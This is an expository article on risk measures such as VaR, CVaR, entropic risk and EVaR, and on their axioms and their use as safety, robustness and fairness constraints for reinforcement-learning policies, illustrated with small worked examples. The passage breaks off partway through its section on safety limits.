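# Risk measures as specifications of safety, robustness and fairness for learned policies

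## From the average outcome to a measure of risk

A risk measure is a function that assigns a single number to an uncertain quantity, such as the losses on a portfolio over the next year or the damage a robot does in a day's work. Risk measures come from finance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from rewards and penalties, have since adopted them to require more of a learned system than a good average. The same few formulas appear in work on safety (bad runs should be rare, or at least mild), robustness (the system should cope if the designer's model of the world is wrong) and fairness (harm should not be concentrated on a few people).

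### Policies, episodes and costs

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, a reward or a cost follows, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions; in what follows it is a rule that a learning algorithm has produced. One run of the process from start to finish is an episode. The total reward over an episode is the return, and the total harm is the cost, usually written $Z$. For an episode of $N$ steps, Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, write it as

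$$Z = c_0(X_0, U_0) + c_1(X_1, U_1) + \cdots + c_{N-1}(X_{N-1}, U_{N-1}) + c_N(X_N),$$

where $X_t$ is the state at step $t$, $U_t$ is the action, $c_t$ is the cost of that step and $c_N$ is a final charge for the state in which the episode ends. The designer decides what counts as a cost. For a city's storm drains, Wang and Chapman suggest the volume of water that exceeds the capacity of the storage tanks. For a course of treatment for blood cancer, the step cost could be the drug dose, and the final charge could be the gap between the patient's blood counts and the healthy range.

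The cost $Z$ is random because the rain or the patient differs between runs of the same policy, so each policy has a distribution of costs. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduces that distribution to its mean and looks for the policy with the lowest mean.

Petrik (2023), in *Safe RL*, a set of summer-school lectures, uses a farm to illustrate the problem with maximising the average outcome. The state is the pest population and the weather, the action is which pesticide to spray and how much, the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide, and one episode is one year. Petrik plots the season's profit under three policies. All of them earn $1,000 on average, but one concentrates the profit far more tightly than the other two, on a chart that runs from a $40,000 loss to a $40,000 gain. An algorithm that maximises expected return has no basis for choosing among them. Which one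 training produces will depend on things like the starting point of the search, which nobody chose with risk in mind. A fourth policy that averaged $1,001 would rank above all three on expected return, even if it occasionally produced a ruinous year.

Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, considers the mean reasonable when a decision recurs many times, fluctuations are acceptable, and the probabilities are trustworthy. Repetition alone is not enough. A driverless car, for example, makes the same kinds of decisions all day but still has to perform well nearly every time.

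The obvious replacements also have problems. Planning for the worst possible cost doesn't help if the cost has a normal or exponential distribution, because the worst case is then infinite for every policy. Wang and Chapman point out that this approach normally requires known bounds on disturbances to the system. It has worked very well where engineers have such bounds, as in aerospace. Another option is to add a penalty for variance, but variance counts unusually low costs as heavily as unusually high ones. Royset constructs two decisions whose costs have the same mean and standard deviation, so no combination of mean and variance can distinguish them, even though one cost can reach 1 and the other never exceeds 1/3.

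### Two policies with the same mean

To see how the main measures work, suppose there are ten equally likely cases. Policy A has a loss of 2 in every case, while Policy B has a loss of 0 in nine cases and 20 in the tenth. Both have an average loss of 2.

Royset defines a risk measure as any rule that assigns a number, possibly infinite, to each random variable, provided that a variable certain to take some value is assigned that value. Every risk measure therefore gives A a score of 2, and only B's score can differ between measures. The mean and the worst case are both risk measures. The probability that the cost exceeds some limit is not, because it would give a cost that is always 2 a score of 0 or 1. Royset puts such probabilities in a separate class, "measures of reliability".

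**Value-at-risk.** Value-at-risk, or VaR, is a quantile. Choose a risk level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the share of worst outcomes that is of concern. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge 1-\alpha\},$$

the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Take $\alpha = 0.2$. Policy B costs 0 with probability 0.9, which is more than the required 0.8, so its VaR is 0. The VaR of A is 2. A designer who ranks policies by VaR at this level will pick B, and would still pick it if the tenth case cost 2,000, since VaR marks where the tail begins and does not depend on how far the tail extends. It can also be jumpy. For B it is 0 at every $\alpha$ from 0.1 upwards and 20 at every $\alpha$ below.

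VaR has the same problem in Royset's pair of decisions, which have smooth distributions rather than ten discrete cases. At $\alpha = 0.2$, VaR is 0.106 for the decision whose loss can reach 1 and 0.122 for the decision whose loss never exceeds 1/3, so choosing the lower VaR selects the decision with the worse tail.

**Conditional value-at-risk.** Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Since VaR at each level picks out one point of the distribution, CVaR is also an average of VaRs:

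$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst share is two cases out of ten. For B, these are the 20 and one of the zeros, which average 10. For A, both are 2, so the average is 2. CVaR therefore ranks A and B in the opposite order from VaR. The ranking also reverses for Royset's two decisions, whose CVaRs are 0.404 and 0.230.

For continuous distributions, CVaR is the mean cost given that the cost is beyond VaR, as its name suggests. Petrik and Royset both warn that this fails when a lump of probability sits exactly at VaR. Policy B has a CVaR of 10, but its mean cost is 2 given a cost of at least 0, and 20 given a cost above 0. The correct calculation splits the lump at zero and includes only as much of it as is needed to make up the worst fifth of outcomes.

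There is another way to write CVaR, and most algorithms start from it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{s}\left\{\, s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(Z-s,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

Here $s$ is a threshold. Royset reads it as money that a firm sets aside in advance: the firm pays $s$ now, and any cost beyond $s$ hurts at a rate of $1/\alpha$. The search for the best threshold for policy B at $\alpha = 0.2$ goes like this:

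- With $s = 20$ there is never an overshoot, and the total is 20.
- With $s = 10$ there is an overshoot of 10 in one case out of ten, so 1 on average. Multiplied by 5 and added to 10, that gives 15.
- With $s = 0$ the average overshoot is 2, and the total is 10.
- With $s = -1$ the average overshoot is 3, and the total is 14.

The minimum is 10, which is the CVaR, and the threshold that attains it is 0, which is the VaR.

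Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proved this formula and explained why it is useful. The definition of CVaR as a tail average seems to require finding the VaR first. The threshold formula doesn't, and yields the VaR as a by-product. The expression in braces is convex in $s$, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. It is also an ordinary expectation, which means that one can estimate it by averaging over samples. Best of all, one can minimise over the threshold and the decision together, which for a policy $\pi$ with cost $Z_\pi$ means minimising

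$$E\left[\, s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(Z_\pi - s,\, 0)\right]$$

over both $\pi$ and $s$. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problems the loss is linear in the decision, and with a finite sample of scenarios the whole task becomes a linear program. The cost of a neural-network policy is not a convex function of the network's weights, so that guarantee is lost in most of machine learning. The rewriting as an expectation survives.

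CVaR equals the mean at level $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0. For policy B, it is 2 at $\alpha = 1$, 4 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 10 at $\alpha = 0.2$, and 20 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and below.

**Entropic risk.** The entropic risk measure has no cut-off at all. It takes the exponential of the cost, averages, and then takes the logarithm to get back to the original units:

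$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{\beta Z}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

The exponential gives large costs more weight in the average, and a larger $\beta$ increases that weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the nine free cases of policy B contribute $e^0 = 1$ each and the bad case contributes $e^2 \approx 7.39$. The average is about 1.64, its logarithm is about 0.494, and dividing by 0.1 gives about 4.9. The measure approaches the mean as $\beta$ goes to 0 and the worst case as $\beta$ grows.

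A given $\beta$ is harder to interpret. For small values the measure is close to the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so Wang and Chapman interpret $\beta$ loosely as a weight on variance. The approximation is already poor for policy B, whose variance is 36, giving 3.8 instead of 4.9. Petrik adds that the degree of caution depends on the currency. If we express the same costs in units a tenth the size, so that the bad case is 200, and keep $\beta$ at 0.1, the entropic risk of B is about 177, or 17.7 in the old units. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because "the worst fifth" means the same thing in any unit.

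| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | tie |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 2 | 0 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 2 | 10 | A |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 2 | 4.9 | A |
| Worst case | 2 | 20 | A |

### Costs, rewards and the meaning of α

Two differences of convention cause a good deal of confusion in this literature. One is the sign. The formulas above are for costs, where the bad tail is on the right. Much of reinforcement learning works with returns, where the bad tail is on the left. To convert, set $X = -Z$ and flip the sign of the result. That turns the formulas into the ones Petrik uses:

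$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\{t : P(X \ge t) \ge 1-\alpha\},$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{s}\left\{ s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(s - X,\,0)\big]\right\},$$

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log E\big[e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

For returns, the formula takes a maximum over thresholds instead of a minimum and uses the shortfall instead of the overshoot, so higher values are better. Policy B's return is 0 nine times and −20 once. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is −10, compared with −2 for A, so A is still better by this measure.

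Sources also differ in how they define the level. Here $\alpha$ always means the share of worst outcomes, as it does for Wang and Chapman and for Petrik, and a smaller $\alpha$ is more cautious. Royset uses the same letter for the share of outcomes outside the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev also define the level as the share outside the tail, with typical values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, so their CVaR at 0.95 is CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ in the present notation. Someone who misses this difference can end up with a system that averages over the worst 95% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%.

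### The same ten numbers as episodes, models or people

Nothing in the arithmetic depended on what the ten cases are.

Suppose they are episodes, say ten days of driving under one policy on the same roads. Policy B does no harm on nine days and has a serious accident on the tenth. Requiring CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ to be at most 5 is then a safety requirement. Policy A meets it and B doesn't, but both would meet a limit of 5 on the mean or on VaR.

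The ten cases could also be ten candidate models of the world, with each number standing for the policy's average cost if that model is true. Petrik separates randomness in the environment (aleatory uncertainty) from ignorance about the environment (epistemic uncertainty). On the farm, the weather is aleatory and the pests' response to a pesticide is epistemic. If the 20 is the cost of a bad year, good years will offset it, but if it is the cost under a bad model and that model is true, the farm will average 20 a year however long it runs. The CVaR limit is now a robustness requirement, because the policy has to do tolerably well on average across the least favourable fifth of the models. In Petrik's notation the risk measure sits outside an expectation, $\mathrm{Risk}\big[E[\text{return} \mid \text{model}]\big]$, so the designer averages over luck within each model and is cautious only about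 which model is right. Petrik also notes that often nobody knows the probabilities of the models.

The ten cases can also be ten people whom the policy affects, with each number giving the average cost to one person. Under policy B, nine people bear no cost and the tenth bears all of it. The level $\alpha = 0.2$ now refers to the worst-off fifth of the population, and a limit on CVaR is a fairness requirement. A VaR of 0 does not reflect the tenth person's cost at all. Royset lists fair machine learning among the emerging applications of risk measures.

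The central claim of the subject is that one formula can express all three requirements. This has some mathematical support, at least for robustness. Royset shows that the CVaR of a cost equals its expected value under the most pessimistic of a set of altered probabilities, so a cautious person who trusts the probabilities and a risk-neutral person who distrusts them can arrive at the same number. But although the formula is the same for each requirement, the probabilities mean different things. For episodes they are frequencies, for models they are degrees of belief, and for people they are shares of a population, with no chance involved. A property that looks sensible in one reading may therefore look odd in another. For example, the CVaR of 10 for policy B came from averaging a 20 with a 0. This seems harmless if the two numbers are for two days, but less clearly so if they are for two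 people, since the second person's good fortune does nothing for the first.

### From bank reserves to reinforcement learning

Royset traces risk measures to financial engineering, where banks and insurers needed to work out how much to hold in reserve against future losses. Heath, in the abstract of a talk called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, described VaR as the principal tool for measuring financial risk at the end of the 1990s and warned that it could discourage diversification. He also co-wrote the paper of the same name, in which Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a risk measure ought to have and called measures with all four "coherent". CVaR is coherent, but VaR is not. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit that paper with starting the theory. Rockafellar and Uryasev presented a practical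 way to compute and optimise CVaR in a September 1999 preprint, later published in the Journal of Risk as *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000). They did not claim to have invented the tail average, and noted that similar quantities already existed in stochastic programming. Their proof assumed continuous distributions, but their 2002 paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, also covered distributions with lumps, including finite sets of scenarios like the ten cases above.

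Wang and Chapman credit a 1994 paper by Heger with introducing several risk measures to machine learning, including expected utility, a combination of mean and variance, and a quantity that resembles VaR. Until the early 2000s, researchers working on autonomous systems more broadly tended to use the entropic measure, which they often call exponential utility. This measure belongs to a tradition of modelling attitudes to risk with utility functions that goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. It remains popular, partly because it takes much less computation to optimise over many steps than CVaR does. CVaR has become more popular since then, and Wang and Chapman say this is because people can understand what it measures and because it satisfies the axioms for coherence.

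## The axioms, and the families of measures they allow

Artzner and colleagues wrote their four axioms for banks, where a risk score is an amount of capital to hold in reserve. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, applied them to robots. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes the owner of a driverless car pay a deposit before the car goes out, large enough to cover the crashes, repairs and delays it may cause. The deposit is the risk measure $\rho(Z)$, with all costs in money. They propose six axioms that a sensible rule for setting the deposit should satisfy, the four for coherence and two more.

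### What each axiom requires of a policy

Monotonicity requires that if $Z \le Z'$ in every case, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$. If one car costs less than another in both sun and rain, the agency can't demand a larger deposit for it. For a learned policy, training can't reduce the measured risk by making some cases worse and none better. Monotonicity is the hardest axiom to give up, but someone who cares about equality might reject it because, when the cases are people, it forbids preferring a policy that harms everyone equally to one that harms some of them less and nobody more.

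Translation invariance means that $\rho(Z + c) = \rho(Z) + c$ for any fixed cost $c$. The score is then in the same units as the cost, and adding the same fixed cost to two policies can't change which of them is better. This is a drawback if the tolerable amount of risk depends on what has already happened. A patient who is already close to the maximum safe dose should perhaps get the more cautious of two treatments, even if the other is better for a patient just starting treatment.

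Positive homogeneity requires that $\rho(\lambda Z) = \lambda\rho(Z)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$. Majumdar and Pavone justify it as a change of currency. But the axiom is less obvious when the measured quantity itself grows tenfold, rather than just its units changing. A storm drain that overflows by ten times the volume may do far more than ten times the damage once the water reaches houses, so a designer who measures overflow in litres may want the risk score to rise faster than the volume.

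Subadditivity means that $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. It is useful for certification because limits on the parts add up to a limit on the whole. If two robots' costs each have a CVaR of at most 5, their total cost has a CVaR of at most 10, however their failures are correlated. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity suits low-level control. They give the example of a humanoid robot that incurs one penalty when its torso leans and another when its gaze drifts off a target. The robot can't do one of these tasks without the other, so it isn't clear what the sum of the separate risks would mean.

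Convexity follows from the last two axioms, and some families keep it while dropping them:

$$\rho(\lambda Z + (1-\lambda)Z') \le \lambda\rho(Z) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Z'), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Under convexity, sharing a task between two policies is no riskier than the weighted average of their risks. Sharing means that each policy does part of the work in every case. Convexity does not cover tossing a coin to pick one policy for the whole episode. A designer with a hard limit on cost may disagree with this axiom. Suppose that any cost above 10 counts as failure, and that two policies each cost 24 in half of the cases and 0 in the rest, but never fail in the same case. Either policy alone fails half the time, while an even split fails every time because it always costs 12.

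Law invariance makes the score depend only on the distribution of $Z$. If two cases are equally likely, a cost of 1 in the first and 10 in the second gets the same score as the reverse. This lets a designer estimate the score from a log of costs, with no record of what caused them. But a car that breaks down on quiet days also gets the same score as one that breaks down equally often on days when the rest of the fleet does too, and someone responsible for the whole fleet would want to distinguish them.

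The last of Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms is comonotone additivity. If two costs $Z$ and $Z'$ always rise and fall together, then $\rho(Z+Z') = \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Subadditivity allows the risk of a sum to be less than the sum of the risks, because diversification can reduce risk. Comonotone additivity rules out that reduction for costs that move together, because neither offsets the other.

### Mean plus variance, and value-at-risk

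Mean plus variance breaks monotonicity. Take a cost that is 0 or −10 with equal chance (a negative cost is a gain). It never exceeds a sure cost of 0, but its mean is −5 and its variance is 25, so it scores 20, while the sure 0 scores 0. An algorithm that minimises this score will choose the sure 0 and give up a possible gain that carries no risk of loss. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with no gains in it. Across four equally likely cases, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first never costs more than the second, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.4375, so the robot chooses the second.

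Switching to the standard deviation doesn't solve this. Royset compares a cost of 0 or −2 with a cost of 0 or −1 in the same two cases. The mean plus twice the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first still gets the higher risk even though it never costs more. One fix is to count only deviations above the mean, which gives a coherent measure, the mean plus the standard semideviation.

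VaR is monotone but not subadditive. Suppose a system has two independent parts, each of which has a loss of 20 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.15$, each part has a VaR of 0. The probability that at least one part has a loss is 0.19, which is above 0.15, so the VaR of the sum is 20. An engineer who certified each part separately by its VaR would miss the system's risk. At the same level, CVaR is 13.3 for each part and 21.3 for the sum, which is less than the parts' total of 26.7.

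The same flaw makes VaR a poor guide to spreading risk. Royset divides $1 million between two independent investments, each of which loses $2 per dollar with probability 0.1 and earns $1 per dollar otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$, VaR is lowest when all the money goes into one investment, at −$1 million (an apparent profit) compared with $0.5 million for an even split. The even split reduces the chance of losing the full $2 million from 0.1 to 0.01, and its CVaR is lower, at $0.65 million compared with $2 million for the single investment.

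### From monetary to spectral measures

Each family keeps the axioms of the one before it, so the families are nested. Monetary measures are monotone and translation-invariant. Convex measures add convexity, which excludes VaR. Coherent measures add positive homogeneity, which excludes entropic risk, as the earlier change-of-currency example showed. Spectral measures add law invariance and comonotone additivity.

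| Measure | Monotone | Translation-invariant | Convex | Positively homogeneous | Comonotone additive | Narrowest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | spectral |
| Mean plus semideviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | coherent |
| EVaR (defined below) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | coherent |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | yes | no | no | convex |
| VaR | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | monetary |
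| Mean plus variance | no | yes | yes | no | no | none |

Most of these entries agree with a table in Majumdar and Pavone, but that table lists law invariance as the only axiom that mean plus variance satisfies. The measure is also translation-invariant, because adding a fixed cost raises the mean by that amount and leaves the variance unchanged.

A spectral measure sorts the outcomes from worst to best and takes a weighted average:

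$$\rho_\phi(Z) = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du.$$

Here $u$ is the position in the ranking, with 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best. The weight function $\phi$ is never negative, never increases with $u$, and integrates to 1. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, list the common choices:

- The mean has $\phi(u) = 1$ throughout.
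- CVaR has $\phi(u) = 1/\alpha$ up to $u = \alpha$ and 0 after it.
- A mean-CVaR mixture has $\phi(u) = \omega + (1-\omega)/\alpha$ up to $u = \alpha$ and $\omega$ after it, where $\omega$ is the share given to the mean.
- Exponential weights have $\phi(u) = k e^{-ku}/(1-e^{-k})$, and a larger $k$ is more cautious.

Moghimi and Ku criticize CVaR for giving zero weight to outcomes outside the worst share $\alpha$. As long as the worst share stays the same, changes in the other outcomes don't affect the score, a problem the literature calls "blindness to success". The last two choices of weight function avoid this by giving every outcome some weight.

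Distortion measures generalize spectral measures by dropping the requirement that worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. They apply a function $g$ to the cumulative probabilities, and the slope of $g$ replaces $\phi$. If $g$ is concave, its slope never increases and the measure is spectral. VaR is the distortion measure whose $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $\alpha$, which puts all the weight on one quantile. Majumdar and Pavone, however, use "distortion risk metric" only for spectral measures.

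Every spectral measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Royset describes a theorem of Kusuoka's that, under mild conditions, any law-invariant coherent measure equals the highest value given by a set of such averages. Nearly all coherent measures can therefore be built from CVaRs.

### How the weights change a ranking

Policy B, as before, has a loss of 20 in one case out of ten and no loss in the rest. Policy C has a loss of 6 in five cases out of ten and no loss in the rest. Policy C has a higher mean loss than policy B but a smaller worst-case loss.

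| Weights | Policy B | Policy C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 4 | 6 | B |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 10 | 6 | C |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.2 | 6 | 4.5 | C |
| Exponential, k = 1 | 3.0 | 3.7 | B |
| Exponential, k = 3 | 5.5 | 4.9 | C |

The measures in all six rows satisfy every axiom above, so the axioms don't determine which policy is better. The preferred policy changes at $\alpha = 1/3$ for CVaR, at about $k = 2.3$ for exponential weights, and at $\omega = 0.8$ for the mixture.

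Some pairs of policies rank the same way whatever the weights. Royset points out that if one policy's CVaR is at least as low as another's at every level, its score is also at least as low under any measure that Kusuoka's theorem covers. Policy A, whose cost is always 2, beats B in this sense. A designer can plot CVaR against $\alpha$ for each candidate policy, and only has to decide on the weights if the curves cross.

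### Optimized certainty equivalents and EVaR

The optimized certainty equivalents are a family that cuts across the others. They generalise the threshold formula for CVaR. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) writes them for losses in essentially this form:

$$\rho(Z) = \inf_s \left\{ s + E\big[v(Z - s)\big] \right\}.$$

The function $v$ sets how much an overshoot hurts and an undershoot helps. The result is the mean when $v(t) = t$, CVaR when $v(t) = \max(t,0)/\alpha$, and entropic risk when $v(t) = (e^{\beta t}-1)/\beta$. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024) notes that every measure in the family is convex but some, such as entropic risk, are not coherent.

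The family also contains a repaired version of mean plus $c$ times the variance. It uses $v(t) = t + ct^2$ for $t$ down to $-1/(2c)$ and holds $v$ constant at $-1/(4c)$ below that, so that a very low cost is never penalized. With $c = 1$, the cost of 0 or −10 now scores −0.25 instead of 20, so it correctly ranks as better than the sure 0, which still scores 0. The repaired measure agrees with mean plus $c$ times the variance only when no outcome lies more than $1/(2c)$ below the mean. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) states the equivalent condition for returns.

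Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, starts from entropic risk and restores positive homogeneity. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) credits it to Ahmadi-Javid, who introduced it in 2011 and 2012. The derivation uses Chernoff's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large cost for any $\beta > 0$:

$$P(Z \ge \ell) \le e^{-\beta \ell}\,E\big[e^{\beta Z}\big].$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solve for $\ell$. The answer is $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) + \ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$, and the cost exceeds it with probability at most $\alpha$, so it is an upper bound on VaR. Each $\beta$ gives a different bound. EVaR is the lowest of them:

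$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \inf_{\beta > 0}\left\{ \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

For policy B at $\alpha = 0.2$, the bound is 4.9 + 16.1 = 21.0 with $\beta = 0.1$, 9.3 + 8.0 = 17.3 with $\beta = 0.2$, and 15.4 + 3.2 = 18.6 with $\beta = 0.5$. The minimum is about 17.3. Because the bound is minimized over $\beta$, the designer no longer has to choose it, and if the currency changes, the best $\beta$ changes with it.

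EVaR is never below CVaR, which is never below VaR; for B the three are 17.3, 10 and 0. EVaR is the tightest upper bound on the other two only among bounds that come from Chernoff's inequality. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) calls it the tightest upper bound on both, which is too strong because CVaR is a closer bound on VaR. EVaR responds to more of the distribution than CVaR does. If eight of B's nine zero outcomes become gains of 5, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ stays at 10 and EVaR falls to 16.7. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) therefore describes EVaR as strictly monotone and CVaR as only monotone. EVaR loses this advantage if the worst outcome has probability $\alpha$ or more, because it then equals the worst case, as it does for policy C, where it is 6.

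EVaR is coherent but not spectral. Spectral measures are comonotone, meaning that when costs rise together, the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, identified the best comonotone measure that lies below EVaR, which would be unnecessary if EVaR were already comonotone. For example, suppose that in ten equally likely cases one cost is 20 in the worst case, another is 20 in the worst five, and both are otherwise zero. Their EVaRs at $\alpha = 0.2$ are 17.3 and 20, but the EVaR of their sum is 36.7 rather than 37.3, a small reduction for diversification even though the costs rise together.

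### Do the axioms exclude too much?

Majumdar and Pavone conclude that robots should use measures that satisfy all six axioms, that is, spectral risk measures. They raise the familiar problems with the mean and the worst case, and they also object to reshaping the cost function until minimizing the average produces good behavior. They call this "cost function hacking" and warn that it can make a robot act irrationally. They also cite the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which replaced VaR with CVaR in its market risk guidelines in 2014.

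*Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (Di Castro, Oren and Mannor, 2019) replies that even the coherent family is too narrow. Its example is a gambler who wins or loses a dollar with equal probability at each step and must stop on reaching zero. The risk is defined as the probability of going bankrupt within the next $k$ steps. A gambler with more than $k$ dollars can't go bankrupt in that time, but the variance of the winnings is highest there. Close to zero, the risk is greatest, but the variance is low because the game may soon end.

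CVaR has the same flaw. Over two bets, a gambler with $1 goes bankrupt with probability 0.5 and can lose at most $1, so the CVaR of the loss at $\alpha = 0.25$ is 1. A gambler with $3 can't go bankrupt but loses $2 with probability 0.25, so the CVaR is higher, at 2. Di Castro and colleagues instead use simulated data to fit a function that maps the gap between the actual and the expected return to a risk score, a procedure they call "risk-shaping". The fitted function is bell-shaped and therefore not convex.

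The example shows that CVaR may not track the danger if a designer applies it to whatever quantity is convenient, but it is a weaker argument against coherence. Dollars lost were the wrong cost, since the gambler feared bankruptcy. If the cost is 1 for bankruptcy and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability that Di Castro and colleagues wanted, and the mean is coherent. The disagreement is about whether the cost or the risk measure should encode an unusual preference over outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone's framework requires it in the cost, which then has to express everything that matters. Risk-shaping puts it in the measure, but then a policy that is better in every case is no longer guaranteed a better score.

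### Inferring a measure from people's choices

Adding axioms can narrow the family of allowed measures. Royset reports that monotonicity, law invariance, a continuity condition and an axiom called "no reward for concentration" together leave only CVaR, though they don't determine its level $\alpha$.

Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from people who face the same kind of risk, and giving it to the robot. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour and usually assumes that the person minimises expected cost. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues assumed only that the person follows some coherent measure. They asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute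 of training data per person, their model predicted the driving better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a crash was possible. The drivers ranged from roughly risk-neutral to highly risk-averse.

A single choice between policies reveals little about a person's attitude to risk, because strong caution about a moderate harm can lead to the same choice as mild caution about a severe one. Someone who prefers policy C to policy B could be using CVaR at any level below 1/3, or exponential weights with any $k$ above 2.3. They could also be risk-neutral and think the accident in B is twice as bad as the designer assumed. With a cost of 40 instead of 20 for the accident, B has a mean cost of 4, while C's is still 3.

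Better questions make a person's risk preferences easier to estimate. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the situations most likely to expose a part of the person's preferences that earlier answers left open, and find that the estimates converge faster. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, try to recover a spectral measure and the cost function together by repeatedly setting the probabilities of the outcomes and observing which action the person picks. They prove that randomly designed questions will identify the right pair as the number of questions goes to infinity, and in simulations their designed questions found it much faster. But the proof assumes a finite list of candidates that includes the truth. Without such an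 assumption, they write, whether behaviour can identify a coherent measure "largely remains unresolved".

The same behaviour could also lead to different risk measures, depending on the family the researcher starts with. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2016) searches all convex measures for one that fits a person's stated preferences, while *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) fits measures built from value functions, which describe how a person weighs gains and losses.

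Even a perfect estimate of how one person behaves wouldn't tell a designer how a policy ought to behave. Singh and colleagues' ten drivers differed in how cautious they were, so a designer copying them would have to choose whose caution to copy. They were also playing a game in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt, so the level of caution they accepted for themselves may be a poor guide to what a pedestrian would accept from a real car.

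## Safety as a limit on the tail of the cost

To turn a risk measure into a safety requirement, a designer picks a cost that counts harm and sets a limit $d$. The policy then has to earn as much reward as it can within the limit. Three kinds of limit are common:

- **Expected cost:** $E[Z] \le d$. An MDP with this kind of limit is a constrained MDP, or CMDP, the usual starting point for safe reinforcement learning.
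- **Chance constraint:** $P(Z > d) \le \alpha$. At most a share $\alpha$ of episodes may cost more than $d$.
- **CVaR constraint:** $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le d$. The worst share $\alpha$ of episodes may cost at most $d$ on average.

With $d = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the three policies from the earlier examples come out differently:

| Policy | Mean cost | P(cost > 5) | CVaR | Limits met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
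| A: always 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | all three |
| B: 20 in one case of ten | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | expected cost and chance |
| C: 6 in five cases of ten | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | expected cost only |

### How the three limits relate

A CVaR limit implies the other two. $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ averages $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ over $u$ from 0 to $\alpha$, and $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ never rises as $u$ grows, so

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \le d.$$

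The cost therefore stays at or below $d$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, which is the chance constraint. The expected-cost limit also holds, because the mean is the average of $\mathrm{VaR}_u$ over all $u$ from 0 to 1, and extending the average beyond $\alpha$ adds only values no larger than those already included.

A policy can satisfy the chance constraint without satisfying the CVaR constraint. Policy B costs more than 5 in one case in ten, which is within the permitted one in five, but its CVaR is 10. The chance constraint is equivalent to a limit of $d$ on VaR, so, like VaR, it does not measure how far an accident's cost exceeds $d$.

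An expected-cost limit does restrict the tail if costs can't be negative, but only loosely:

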